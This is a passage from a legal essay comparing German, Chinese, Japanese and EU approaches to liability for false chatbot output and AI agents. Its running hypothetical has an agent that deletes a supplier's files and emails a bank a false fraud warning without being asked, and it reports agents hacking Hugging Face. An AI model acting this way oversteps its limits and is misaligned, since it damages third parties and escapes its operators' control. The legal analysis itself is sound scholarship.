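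The court's treatment of free speech fits a little awkwardly with the view that output is the company's own act. Some of the contested sentences were opinions, which German law protects strongly. The court held that Google could in principle rely on this protection but gave it less weight, because the opinion came from an algorithm and was not any person's conviction. Google was therefore responsible for the overview as a speaker but did not have a speaker's full freedom of opinion. One can defend this by saying that a company may be answerable for a machine it runs without sharing the machine's "opinions", but then the output is no longer quite like the company's own speech.

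The model's unpredictability also counted against Google. By the hearing, the overview had changed and even warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar kind, so Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims. D could hardly rule out another false warning either.

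Some of the publishers' claims failed. They also wanted to stop Google from linking them to a debt-collection company, but the court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove the link was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Another sentence they complained of was not in the overview. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported in June that Google would appeal and that the judgment was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

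### The contrary ruling in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the same product. A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI texts named cheap imitations when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands. The court refused the injunction the distributor sought under EU trade mark law and German unfair-competition law.

To infringe a trade mark, a company must use it in its own commercial communication and have some control over that use. LG Berlin II found that Google met neither condition. It reasoned that an average user would recognise the AI text as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content. The court also found that Google did not steer the text's content, which depended entirely on what third parties had published. It thought no disclaimer was necessary.

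The different legal basis explains part of the disagreement. The perfume distributor wanted its brand names kept out of the texts whatever the source. It did not complain that the AI had invented anything, and it expressly did not argue that Google had failed to act after a complaint. But the two courts also disagree about what users believe and how much control Google has, and the difference between trade mark law and the civil code cannot explain those disagreements.

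Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, which it considers closer to how AI search works, and fears that companies would otherwise suppress too much. Vetrugno sees the German courts converging on liability, citing Munich, Hamburg, Hamm and a Frankfurt decision of September 2025, but does not mention Berlin. The Frankfurt decision gives this view modest support, since the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an overview on competition grounds. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) describes the ruling more cautiously, saying that such liability is "not per se excluded".

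The Munich court has the better argument on invented claims. The Berlin court reasoned mainly that the content depends on what others have published, which is not true when the model makes up a connection that appears on no page. D could hardly rely on that reasoning to defend the fraud warning unless the agent had found the accusation somewhere.

### A clinic's chatbot in Hamm

Both interim injunctions were against companies that had developed the AI system and ran the service. For example, heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that xAI both develops and operates Grok. A case before the higher regional court in Hamm concerned a company that had only put a chatbot on its website.

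Aesthetify GmbH offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors. In April 2025 its chatbot answered a user's question by saying that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association sued. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary of the judgment of 12 May, the court found that the chatbot's answers were misleading commercial practices by the company itself and ordered it to stop. The court applied the Unfair Competition Act, not the civil code.

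The company argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had developed it, and that the training material from the website had been correct. The judges treated the chatbot as a technical means that the company used to talk to customers, even though no human had decided on any particular answer. After the complaint, the company quickly had the chatbot changed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", which the judges took as proof that it had sufficient control.

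The court also found that the company would be liable even if liability required a lack of care. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and a careful business would have realised that a chatbot might invent an answer. The later repair showed that this would have been easy to prevent before launch. This alternative reasoning may be more useful to S than the main reasoning, because it suggests how a judge could find carelessness in a model's unexpected output. However, the case involved an obvious question on a clinic's website, and an agent that writes to a bank without being asked is harder to anticipate.

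Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, expects that Swiss courts would probably decide similarly under their own unfair-competition statute. The Hamm judgment was not final as of June 2026. The court allowed an appeal to the BGH because the attribution of false chatbot answers raises new legal questions, so the BGH may have a chance to revisit the issue for the first time since its autocomplete decision.

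### What S could get from these rulings

S could use the Munich reasoning to seek an injunction against further false warnings. The accusation of fraud damages its business reputation and appears in no source, and the bank had no particular reason to doubt it. It is less clear whether S should seek the injunction against D or F. LG Hamburg held xAI responsible because the post was presented on xAI's account, and the warning to the bank probably went out under F's name. The Hamm judgment also supports an injunction against F, because F chose to use the agent in its business. The Munich court, however, relied on Google's influence over the algorithms, and in S's case D has most of that influence. None of these courts had to choose between developer and deployer, because xAI and Google were both, and the consumer association in Hamm sued only the clinic.

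The deleted files differ because the courts asked whether a company had made or adopted a statement, and a deletion is not a statement. S could still argue that D is a direct interferer because D's software damaged S's property, but the arguments about wording, sources and what readers believe would not help S. S would have to rely on D's control alone, and would first have to show that the files are property or are protected by another right.

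Neither the Hamburg nor the Munich court awarded damages, and the consumer association in Hamm received €260 towards the cost of its warning letter. A company that disobeys such an injunction may have to pay a fine of up to €250,000, but the money goes to the state. Fines also require fault, and the Hamm order explicitly threatens one only for culpable breaches. D could therefore be ordered to prevent further warnings and still avoid a fine for the next one if it had done everything it reasonably could to prevent it.

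For damages claims, these rulings are most promising under § 824, on endangering credit. If a court follows the Munich ruling and treats the output as D's own statement, D can no longer argue that it told the bank nothing. But § 824 still requires that D knew or should have known the statement was untrue. If D did not know, the section excludes damages where the recipient had a legitimate interest in the message, as a bank may well have in a warning about fraud.

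Under § 823(1), too, S would have to prove fault. Treating the message as D's own act does not establish that D was careless. A court in Hangzhou, China, dismissed a user's damages claim over a chatbot's false information for lack of fault. Even the comparison with a human employee is not enough to make D liable, because German employers can avoid liability by showing that they selected and supervised the employee carefully.

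## The view that developers answer only for proven carelessness

Chinese courts and Japan's economy ministry think the victim should have to prove that the developer was careless. In their view, the ordinary fault rule already governs AI, and judges should not stretch it. Under that rule, the victim bears the loss unless someone can show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

The legal argument in China is that the code's default rule is liability for fault. The other arguments concern the industry. Zhao reports that the Supreme People's Court wanted to avoid excessive liability, which could discourage innovation while AI is still at an early stage. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomes the fault rule in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. He says a company that is not at fault owes nothing, so it need not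 constantly fear blame. He considers failure to develop the technology the greatest danger.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, adds a practical argument, which the Beijing News commentator 程 (2026) summarises in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and what the user types. Providers can't foresee every input, and their models produce far too much for anyone to predict, review and intercept each item. Once someone points out a problem, however, the provider can and should act.

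### A wrong address and a promise of ¥100,000

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied this approach in what appears to be China's first judgment on a chatbot's false information. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. According to Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the address was wrong. When the user tried to correct it, the chatbot kept confirming its answer. It also produced a statement that the user would receive ¥100,000 if the information was wrong, and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming ¥9,999 from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

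The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court announced the result on WeChat but had not published the judgment by February 2026. The fullest account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

The user argued that the ¥100,000 was a binding promise. The judges replied that only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations, and AI is neither. They also refused to treat the promise as the company's, because the program was not its agent, representative or messenger and nothing suggested that the company had set it up to offer compensation. They added that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, given how uncertain such a system's output is. The German courts that treated AI text as the operator's own statement were deciding a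 different question, since a company can be responsible for a falsehood without being bound by a promise. Even so, the Hangzhou judges were clearly less willing to treat a model's output as the company's own.

The court then applied article 1165(1), the general fault clause, rather than strict product liability. It classified the chatbot as a service under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and held that the chatbot was not a product because it had no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect. It added that strict liability would overburden providers and hinder innovation.

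One objection to the reasoning about quality is that victims need strict liability more if nobody can inspect a system's quality in advance. The German court in the *Hühnerpest* case shifted the burden of proof for much the same reason.

The Hangzhou court used a three-part test to decide whether the company had been careless, and said the standard would change as the technology develops.

- *Illegal content.* Providers must review toxic, harmful and unlawful output strictly. The duty for merely inaccurate output is weaker. The 2023 rules require effective measures to improve accuracy, which the court read as a duty to make an effort and not as a guarantee of the result. It considered checking every answer in every field of knowledge technically impossible.
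- *Disclosure.* Providers must tell users prominently that a machine generated the content and that it may be wrong. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property, they must also give a clear warning at the right moment.
- *Industry standards.* Providers must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry, so that the service is as reliable as the market average. They must do more if the service offers health care, counselling or emotional companionship.

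The company passed all three. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the required state filing and security assessment, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. It offered an ordinary service for writing and looking things up.

S's case against D would differ from the Hangzhou case in several ways. The user there had seen the warnings, whereas S never used the agent and nobody warned it. The user had also lost nothing, which the judges stressed, according to CTILS. CTILS considers it an open question what providers owe when a false answer does real harm. A claim over a false address that caused no loss is about as weak as a claim can be, so the result is a poor guide to how a court would treat a supplier with €220,000 in losses. The three-part test may matter more than the result, because other courts can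 apply it to stronger claims.

Chinese providers do not always win. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, 人民法院报, mentions a second case, in which a court held the provider liable after its AI system invented criminal charges.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

The Supreme People's Court took up the fault rule in its opinions of 7 September 2026, which guide lower courts and took effect on the day of publication. According to the court's newspaper, it set up a drafting group in 2025, and its highest internal body, the adjudication committee, reviewed the draft word by word. The drafters left open the questions they could not agree on, such as copyright in AI-generated works, and plan to guide judges on these through reference cases first.

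The Chinese text appears in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court's announcement. Article 3 makes fault the default unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault. Judges should take the following into account:

- the setting in which someone used the AI, and how autonomous it is;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
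- the potential risks and how far they reach;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

English summaries tend to attribute the last of these to the parties in general. The Chinese text lists foresight and control as factors for the *user*. For developers, it lists the measures they took and those they could have taken. The list is open-ended, so a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. But the text gives S some support for asking instead whether D could have made its agent request confirmation before deleting files.

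The reference to what was technically possible may also make article 3 stricter than the Hangzhou test. A developer can be as careful as the market average and still omit a cheap precaution. The vaccine manufacturer in the *Hühnerpest* case lost partly because it had omitted affordable precautions.

The fault rule does not cover every AI system. In 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains that AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, comes under product liability because it acts directly on people and property. Courts judge whether the product is defective by considering its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Generative AI, by contrast, mainly outputs digital information and does not itself injure anyone. This division works well for chatbots but badly for agents. D's program has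 no physical form, yet it caused direct harm by deleting S's files.

Article 7 also requires a provider to promptly take measures, such as stopping the content, if automatically generated content violates someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right and the victim notifies the provider. A provider that fails to do so is liable for the harm. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. The same duty applies where a user has deliberately provoked the content, though that user is liable as well.

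The drafters took this rule from the law on internet platforms. Article 1195 of the code makes a platform that ignores a notice liable only for the additional harm that follows. If judges carry over that limit too, article 7 gives S no compensation, because the bank had read the fraud warning before S knew of it and could notify anyone. The deleted files fall outside article 7 because they do not involve personality rights.

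The adjudication committee did not want providers to use this rule to avoid liability. Its members said that companies that take the profits must also take responsibility, and that courts may also apply article 1197, known as the red-flag principle, which covers a platform that knew or should have known of a user's wrongdoing and did nothing. The principle would help a claimant against a developer that had seen a particular falsehood many times, but D had never seen a false warning.

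### Evidence and open-source software

A fault rule helps victims only to the extent that they can prove fault, and the opinions address this problem most firmly in copyright cases. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) quotes the judge Li Jian on how the rule works. The copyright owner first shows that the AI system generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence of where the training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. Li explains that only the developer can obtain this evidence.

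The business reporter 安 (2026) writes in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that judges have no choice here, because under the opinions they should order the developer to produce the material. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls this the most groundbreaking part because it lets courts see inside the black box.

Li's reason applies equally to S, which has no more access to D's records than an illustrator has to a developer's training data. But S is not suing over copyright, so it would have to rely on a more general rule. Under that rule, if a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, a court may assume that they are unfavourable to that party. This could be enough for S to obtain the records of the 3 deletions, but it would help little if D handed over everything and the records did not explain why the agent wrote to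 the bank.

The opinions are more lenient with open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. If a developer supplies, free of charge, some of the code modules needed to build AI software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find it not liable for harm others do with them. The drafters' published commentary justifies this on the grounds that such developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users.

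A bare disclaimer may not be enough to qualify for the exemption. In 虎嗅网's *最高院出台新规* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting compared the licences of several leading Chinese models. Those for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 exclude all warranties and liability in a sentence or two, and the one for Qwen3.8-27B does so at greater length. None describes what the model is for or what could go wrong, so You Yunting doubts that they meet the condition and expects the companies to rewrite them. It is also unclear whether a complete model counts as "some of the code modules". D could not use the exemption anyway, because it supplies its agent commercially.

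### Japan's guidance for humans who decide and machines that replace them

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) defended the existing rules for a different reason. Companies had told the government that they hesitated to develop or adopt AI because there were so few precedents on who would pay for harm. The ministry set up a study group of lawyers and technical experts under Otsuka Tadashi, a law professor at Waseda University, and asked the public for comments. In April 2026, it published *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which is meant to make the outcome of cases easier to predict until there are enough judgments. The guidance creates no new rules and does not bind courts, and the ministry warns that they may not adopt its views.

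The guidance concentrates on article 709, the general tort clause. Under the usual reading, a defendant is negligent if it could have foreseen the damage and breached a duty to avoid it. Japanese product liability covers only movable things, so it can apply to a robot that contains AI but not to software like D's. The study group thought the main difficulty was with systems that act without anyone making a decision at the time, because negligence has always depended on a careless human decision. The group therefore divided AI into two categories according to how people use it.

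*Assistive AI* supports a person who makes the final decision. The user must take the same care as they would without AI. Developers are rarely liable to third parties. They must explain the system's limits and important risks, and after that the user is responsible for catching mistakes.

The study group relied on a 2018 judgment of the Fukushima District Court about a car navigation system. A driver had followed its directions onto a narrow, overgrown road, where trees scratched the car. The court held that the directions were not the legal cause of the scratches. It reasoned that no manufacturer can know the current condition of every road, that the driver is in the best position to judge it, and that the manufacturer had said so on the screen and in the manual. In one of the guidance's examples, a lorry driver follows an AI-generated route down a road that is too narrow and damages a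 customer's goods. The driver is probably negligent and his employer has to pay, but the developer, which had told the haulier that drivers must check the roads, almost certainly does not.

This division of labour does not work if the user cannot see the risk. The guidance gives image generators as an example of assistive AI whose risks are not obvious from the output. Even a designer who studies a generated picture may not notice that it resembles a work they have never seen. Users may then have to gather information or take precautions beforehand, and a court may ask whether the developer should have built in safeguards.

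METI cites a 2001 Supreme Court judgment on karaoke machines to support that second duty. The court held a leasing company liable because it had supplied a machine without checking that the customer had obtained, or at least applied for, a copyright licence. Infringement was so likely that the company had to take precautions against it, even though the customer committed it.

*Substitutive AI* replaces all or part of a human decision. A system belongs in this category only if there is a real need to leave people out, for instance because there is too much work for them, and if it is accurate and safe enough. The benchmark for now is a reasonable person doing the same job, but better systems may become the benchmark as they become common.

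The study group drew on two Supreme Court cases about cash machines. A thief with a genuine card and the right PIN can withdraw a customer's money without any bank employee making a decision, so the court looked at how the bank had set up and managed the whole system. In the same way, a company that uses substitutive AI must choose a suitable task, check that the system is good enough, add human supervision where the system is weak, and watch for a decline in its performance after updates. A company that does all this has no duty to catch every wrong output.

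Visual inspection is one of the guidance's main examples of AI that may be substitutive. A factory that uses AI to look for faulty parts is not negligent merely because the system misses one. Negligence depends on whether the system, if necessary with human checks or in a controlled setting, inspects at least as well as a competent employee, and on whether the factory monitors it properly.

Developers of substitutive AI have to meet a higher standard, because no person checks the output before it can cause harm. They must make the system as accurate and safe as is reasonably feasible, update it to keep it that way, and consider safeguards on the assumption that some bad outputs will occur. They must also tell customers about its weaknesses and where people should stay involved.

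Under the guidance, if a company analysed its risks systematically, for example along the lines of the government's AI guidelines, and an unusual risk still emerged, this counts as evidence that the risk was not foreseeable. Reasonable precautions likewise make a court less likely to find a breach. Neither compliance nor non-compliance with the guidelines is conclusive.

### Which losses stay with the victim

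D's agent is probably substitutive, since F uses it to handle orders without approving each step. The guidance covers AI agents only in a supplementary discussion, but under its general standard S has a fair claim against D for the deleted files, because D knew that the agent sometimes deleted files and could have made it ask for confirmation or keep a copy. If D had recommended backups and F had ignored the advice, S could claim against F instead.

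The claim over the fraud warning is much weaker. D had tested the agent 10,000 times without seeing such a warning, and that kind of effort would count in D's favour under the Japanese guidance. In China, S's notice would come too late. Whether a court could still find D careless depends on how it defines foreseeability. If it finds that both D and F took reasonable care, S bears the €200,000 in lost sales to the extent that the warning caused them.

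People harmed by failures common to the whole industry would be in the same position if judges follow the Hangzhou court and measure care by the market average. If every developer's model invents facts about people at a similar rate, each developer is as careful as the average. A disclaimer to users makes little difference to the person the falsehood is about, who never agreed to anything and may not know the model exists. The first person defamed in a new way also has no claim under the notice rule, however serious the damage.

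Under the Japanese benchmark, a technology can make accidents rarer but leave the remaining victims worse off than before. Suppose that human clerks wrongly delete files in 5 of 10,000 orders, mostly through carelessness. Their employer has to pay for most of these mistakes, because Japanese law makes it liable for negligent employees. If it replaces the clerks with an agent that wrongly deletes files in 3 of 10,000 orders, the agent is better than a reasonable clerk. If its developer and its user have done everything else properly, the victims may all receive nothing.

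Defenders of the fault rule reply that it rewards care. A developer that tests its model, warns its customers and builds in safeguards can avoid liability, whereas strict liability would make it pay damages like any other developer. Zhao expects safeguards, technical records and the handling of complaints to influence how Chinese courts decide, which gives companies a reason to invest in them now.

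A fault rule rewards developers for taking care, which answers the charge that it lets them do as they please. But strict liability rewards care as well, because a developer that prevents an accident does not have to pay for it. The two rules differ mainly over accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, which the victim pays for under a fault rule and the developer pays for under strict liability. The credit developers deserve for taking care does not explain why the victim should bear those losses.

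The rule also rewards developers for testing too little unless courts can say how much testing a careful developer would have done. If D had run its agent only 100 times instead of 10,000, it would have had a 97% chance (0.9997^100) of seeing no deletions, and could then have said truthfully that it knew of no problem. Industry practice, which the Hangzhou court referred to, is a poor guide if the whole industry tests too little.

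Of the arguments for the fault rule, the one about a young industry supports it most directly in cases like S's, because its proponents accept that some victims will go uncompensated for the sake of progress. It is also the most likely to become outdated. According to the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, the size of China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. An industry that size could probably insure against a supplier's lost order files more easily than the supplier could.

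## The view that legislatures must decide

Some lawyers would leave AI liability to parliaments, and they often make two arguments without separating them. The first is that judges have no mandate to decide who bears the risks of an industry. The second is that fault is a poor basis for AI liability, whoever applies it, and that only a statute can replace it. Someone can accept either argument without the other, since a lawyer might trust courts to develop the law and still prefer strict liability, or distrust courts and be content with fault.

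### Judges without a mandate

If S loses against D, the people harmed by agents bear the losses from rare failures, whereas if S wins, developers bear them and probably raise their prices. Critics of judge-made law say that elected representatives should make such choices. A parliament can commission studies, hear insurers and small developers, and set terms that a court cannot, such as a cap on damages or compulsory insurance. A court hears two parties and learns little about the industry beyond what they choose to prove. The Munich judges, for example, had no research department to check Google's claim that liability would make AI search impossible.

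Judgments also apply to past conduct. The maker of the fowl pest vaccine lost under a burden of proof that the court introduced in that same judgment. A legislature can announce a rule in advance and apply it only to later products, as the EU did with its new Product Liability Directive. In most code countries, one court's judgment also doesn't formally bind other courts, so the Munich and Berlin courts could disagree about AI Overviews.

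The standard German example of judicial restraint is a case about an airship. After the airship made a forced landing, an exceptional storm blew it away, and its anchor chain injured a spectator. Statutes already imposed strict liability on railways and cars, but none covered airships. On 11 January 1912 the Reichsgericht held that the defendant was liable only for fault. According to the University of Texas note on the case, the judges required particular care under § 823(1) but found no negligence in the flight, the preparations, the anchoring or the cordon. German lawyers still cite the ruling for the principle that courts may not extend strict-liability statutes by analogy.

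The German parliament did take up the question. The index to its records, the Reichstagsprotokolle, lists debates on an aviation bill whose draft included strict liability. Aircraft came under strict liability in 1922, ten years after the spectator lost the case.

The airship case supports judicial restraint less than it seems to. The Reichsgericht classed the storm as an act of God, and force majeure is a defence even under the Jand'heur rule, so the spectator might have lost in France too. The court also decided the question itself instead of leaving it open for parliament. Under its ruling, bystanders bore the cost of airship accidents that nobody had carelessly caused for the next decade.

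The same difficulty is explicit in Article 4 of the French code, which forbids a judge to refuse to decide S's claim until parliament has acted. The judge may dismiss the claim, but that also decides who bears the loss. Article 5 bans judge-made general rules, so a judgment for S would formally bind only S and D. This answers part of the worry about legitimacy, but in practice it gives other developers little protection. The Jand'heur ruling formally decided a case about one lorry, but it governed French road accidents for 55 years.

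Article 1(2) of the Swiss code instructs judges to decide as a legislator would, but only where the law provides no rule. This seems to give judges the mandate that critics say they lack, though the next paragraph of the article requires them to follow established scholarship and case law. D could argue that there is no such gap, because the Swiss general fault clause already provides that a defendant without fault owes nothing.

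The argument that courts lack a mandate is fairly strong against inventing strict liability for AI, but weak against applying the ordinary fault rule to a new kind of defendant, because legislatures enacted that rule and deliberately left it open-ended.

### The economics of fault and strict liability

The argument about design starts from the incentives each rule gives developers. D's agent can illustrate the usual analysis, which owes much to the American law and economics scholar Steven Shavell.

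The agent deletes files without being asked in 3 of 10,000 runs. If each deletion costs €20,000 to repair, the expected loss is €6 per run. Suppose D could add a confirmation step that costs €2 per run and cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would fall to €2 per run, and the total cost, including the step, would fall from €6 to €4.

Under strict liability, D adds the step because it pays for both precautions and accidents. Under a fault rule, a court that knew these figures would consider it careless to omit the step, so D would again add it, spending €2 to avoid paying €6 in damages.

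The two rules differ over who bears the remaining €2. Under the fault rule, victims bear it, so D can sell a run for €2 (ignoring its other costs). If a run is worth €3 to F, F buys it, even though its total cost, including the victims' share, is €4. Under strict liability, D has to charge €4, so F doesn't buy it. The choice of rule therefore affects what economists call the activity level, which is how much of a risky thing people do, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Courts applying a fault rule rarely ask whether a defendant should have done less of something lawful.

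Strict liability also gives D a reason to take precautions that no judge would think of requiring. If D's engineers discover an unusual training method that prevents deletions, using it reduces the damages D owes under strict liability, but not under a fault rule whose standard D already meets. This matters for AI because its safety methods are still changing and judges understand the technology much less well than developers do.

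The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, D must be able to pay, since a start-up with few assets has little reason to worry about losses that exceed them. Most proposals for strict liability therefore include compulsory insurance. Second, D must capture most of the benefit of its product. If agents benefit people who pay D nothing, strict liability makes D pay for the harm even though it isn't paid for much of the benefit, and there may be too few agents. The Chinese argument about innovation makes most sense in this form. Third, S and F must not be able to prevent the loss more cheaply than D. If F could keep backups for a few cents, a rule that always makes D pay in full would give F less reason to do so.

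Insurers need to estimate how often a loss will occur. D has a rate for deletions. For false fraud warnings, its tests are compatible with any rate from zero to about 3 in 10,000. If one warning costs a supplier €200,000, the expected loss per run is between zero and €60, a range that makes it hard to set a premium. Strict liability leaves this uncertainty in place but moves the risk from S, which may encounter the agent once, to D, which can collect reports from all its customers and learn the true rate.

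Lawyers who accept much of this still disagree about who should pay. Wagner, who would place liability on manufacturers, accepts that strict liability might make users such as F use the system less, but replies that the developer can achieve the same reduction by charging according to use, much as motor insurers do. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, prefers to place liability on a single operator who controls the system and profits from it. That operator would compensate the victim, insure the risk, and recover from others in the supply chain where appropriate.

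Bertolini also doubts that liability makes products much safer. The study finds no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and attributes safety more to regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. If that is right, most of the calculation above no longer supports strict liability. A simpler argument remains, that whoever profits from a risk can spread its cost through prices and insurance, while a chance victim cannot.

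### What European experts and legislators proposed

The European Parliament asked for special liability rules as early as February 2017. Its resolution on robotics called for strict or risk-based liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and raised the possibility of making the most advanced robots legal persons.

The European Commission then appointed an expert group, which reported in 2019. It found that national law gave victims basic protection, but that valid claims could fail because the new systems were complex and hard to predict. As Bertolini recounts, the group recommended liability without fault for operators who control an AI system and benefit from it, and wanted product liability to cover software. It also wanted to narrow or abolish the defence that nobody could have discovered a defect when the product came out. This change matters most for novel behaviour,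 where developers would otherwise rely on that defence. The experts saw no need to make AI systems legal persons.

Parliament largely followed them in a 2020 resolution that proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with force majeure as the only defence. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they had taken all reasonable care, and they could not use the system's autonomy as an excuse. This would have helped S a good deal. D might well have counted as a "backend operator", which Wagner describes as more or less a manufacturer that keeps supplying data and services after the sale.

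The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022, cited a survey in which companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as their most relevant external obstacle (43%). The Commission expected courts to adapt existing rules case by case to reach a just result, which supporters of general clauses regard as the great strength of the codes. The Commission thought this case-by-case approach would leave businesses, especially small ones, unable to predict or insure their liability.

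The directive would have kept national fault rules and made two things easier to prove. A court could order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question. The court could also presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did, on three conditions:

- the claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it after a refusal to disclose;
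- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output;
- the claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

The company could rebut the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation would be too difficult to prove.

This would have helped S only modestly. An agent that handles a retailer's orders is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so S could not have used the directive to obtain D's test records. The directive would have made it easier to prove that carelessness caused an AI system's output, but S would still have had to prove that D was careless, which is the main obstacle in the claim over the false warning. According to the Commission's press release, which TexData reprinted, the Commission would assess the need for no-fault rules five years after the directive entered into force.

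### The Parliament study of July 2025

Bertolini's study is probably the most thorough criticism of that proposal. Its main objection is that the directive splits causation into two parts and makes only one of them easier to prove. In one of its examples, a car with a self-driving mode leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. The owner of the parked vehicle can't rely on the presumption without first showing that the system caused the crash. But the driver may have switched the system off or ignored its warning to take over, and finding out which happened is the expensive part of the case. The victim must therefore prove much of the causal link before the presumption applies.

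Bertolini also questions whether the directive respected national law as much as the Commission claimed. For high-risk systems, it equated fault with breaching specific duties under the AI Act. In many countries, however, medical negligence depends on what a court could expect of the individual doctor in the circumstances. A doctor who used a diagnostic system might therefore face a different standard from a colleague who did not. Bertolini predicts that claimants would conclude that the benefit was too small and go back to familiar national rules.

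The study compares four options. It considers a strict-liability rule for high-risk systems the best, preferably in a directly applicable EU regulation, and a specific fault rule for the same systems an acceptable second choice. It rejects simply withdrawing the directive, because member states would then each make their own rules. But it considers keeping the directive unchanged even worse, since that would have most of the drawbacks of doing nothing and would also obstruct a better law later.

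The case for strict liability is more convincing than the case against withdrawal. Bertolini argues that a uniform rule would prevent fragmentation, but the study's account of the 1985 Product Liability Directive gives some reason to doubt this. Courts in different countries applied the directive very differently, and an evaluation for the Commission found that claimants preferred national contract or tort law in 20% of the cases where the directive could have applied. A strict rule with few concepts to interpret would leave courts less room to diverge, though they would still have to decide which systems are high-risk.

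### How the directive failed, and the debate in late 2026

Parliament suspended its work on the AI Liability Directive until the AI Act had passed. In September 2024 its research service proposed going further, with a regulation covering software in general. But on 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, and IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach, according to law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's briefing *AI Liability* (2025).

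Many members of the European Parliament supported dropping the AI liability directive. In May 2025 the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew it in October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*), and in December the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

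The question returned a year later, mainly because AI agents had started to cause problems for third parties. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

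The European Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin a week earlier, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

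The AI Act is poorly suited to compensating victims. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it for Parliament, points out that its fines can punish a company without giving the victim anything. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, also reports a more candid defence of the withdrawal from Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Bringing back the old text is also hard to defend, because according to the study that Parliament's own legal affairs committee requested, it is worse than nothing.

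No replacement had appeared by the time of the debate, and the Commission's plans do not suggest that one is close. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, mentions rogue AI agents hacking other systems among Europe's current challenges. Its competitiveness chapter promises a blueprint for industrial AI in five sectors and a digital transformation package, but no liability law. National legislatures have mainly addressed narrow parts of the problem. Germany amended its road traffic law in 2021 to cover autonomous cars, and Italy's AI statute of 2025 authorises the government to write rules on the burden of proof in civil claims.

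### Deciding cases in the meantime

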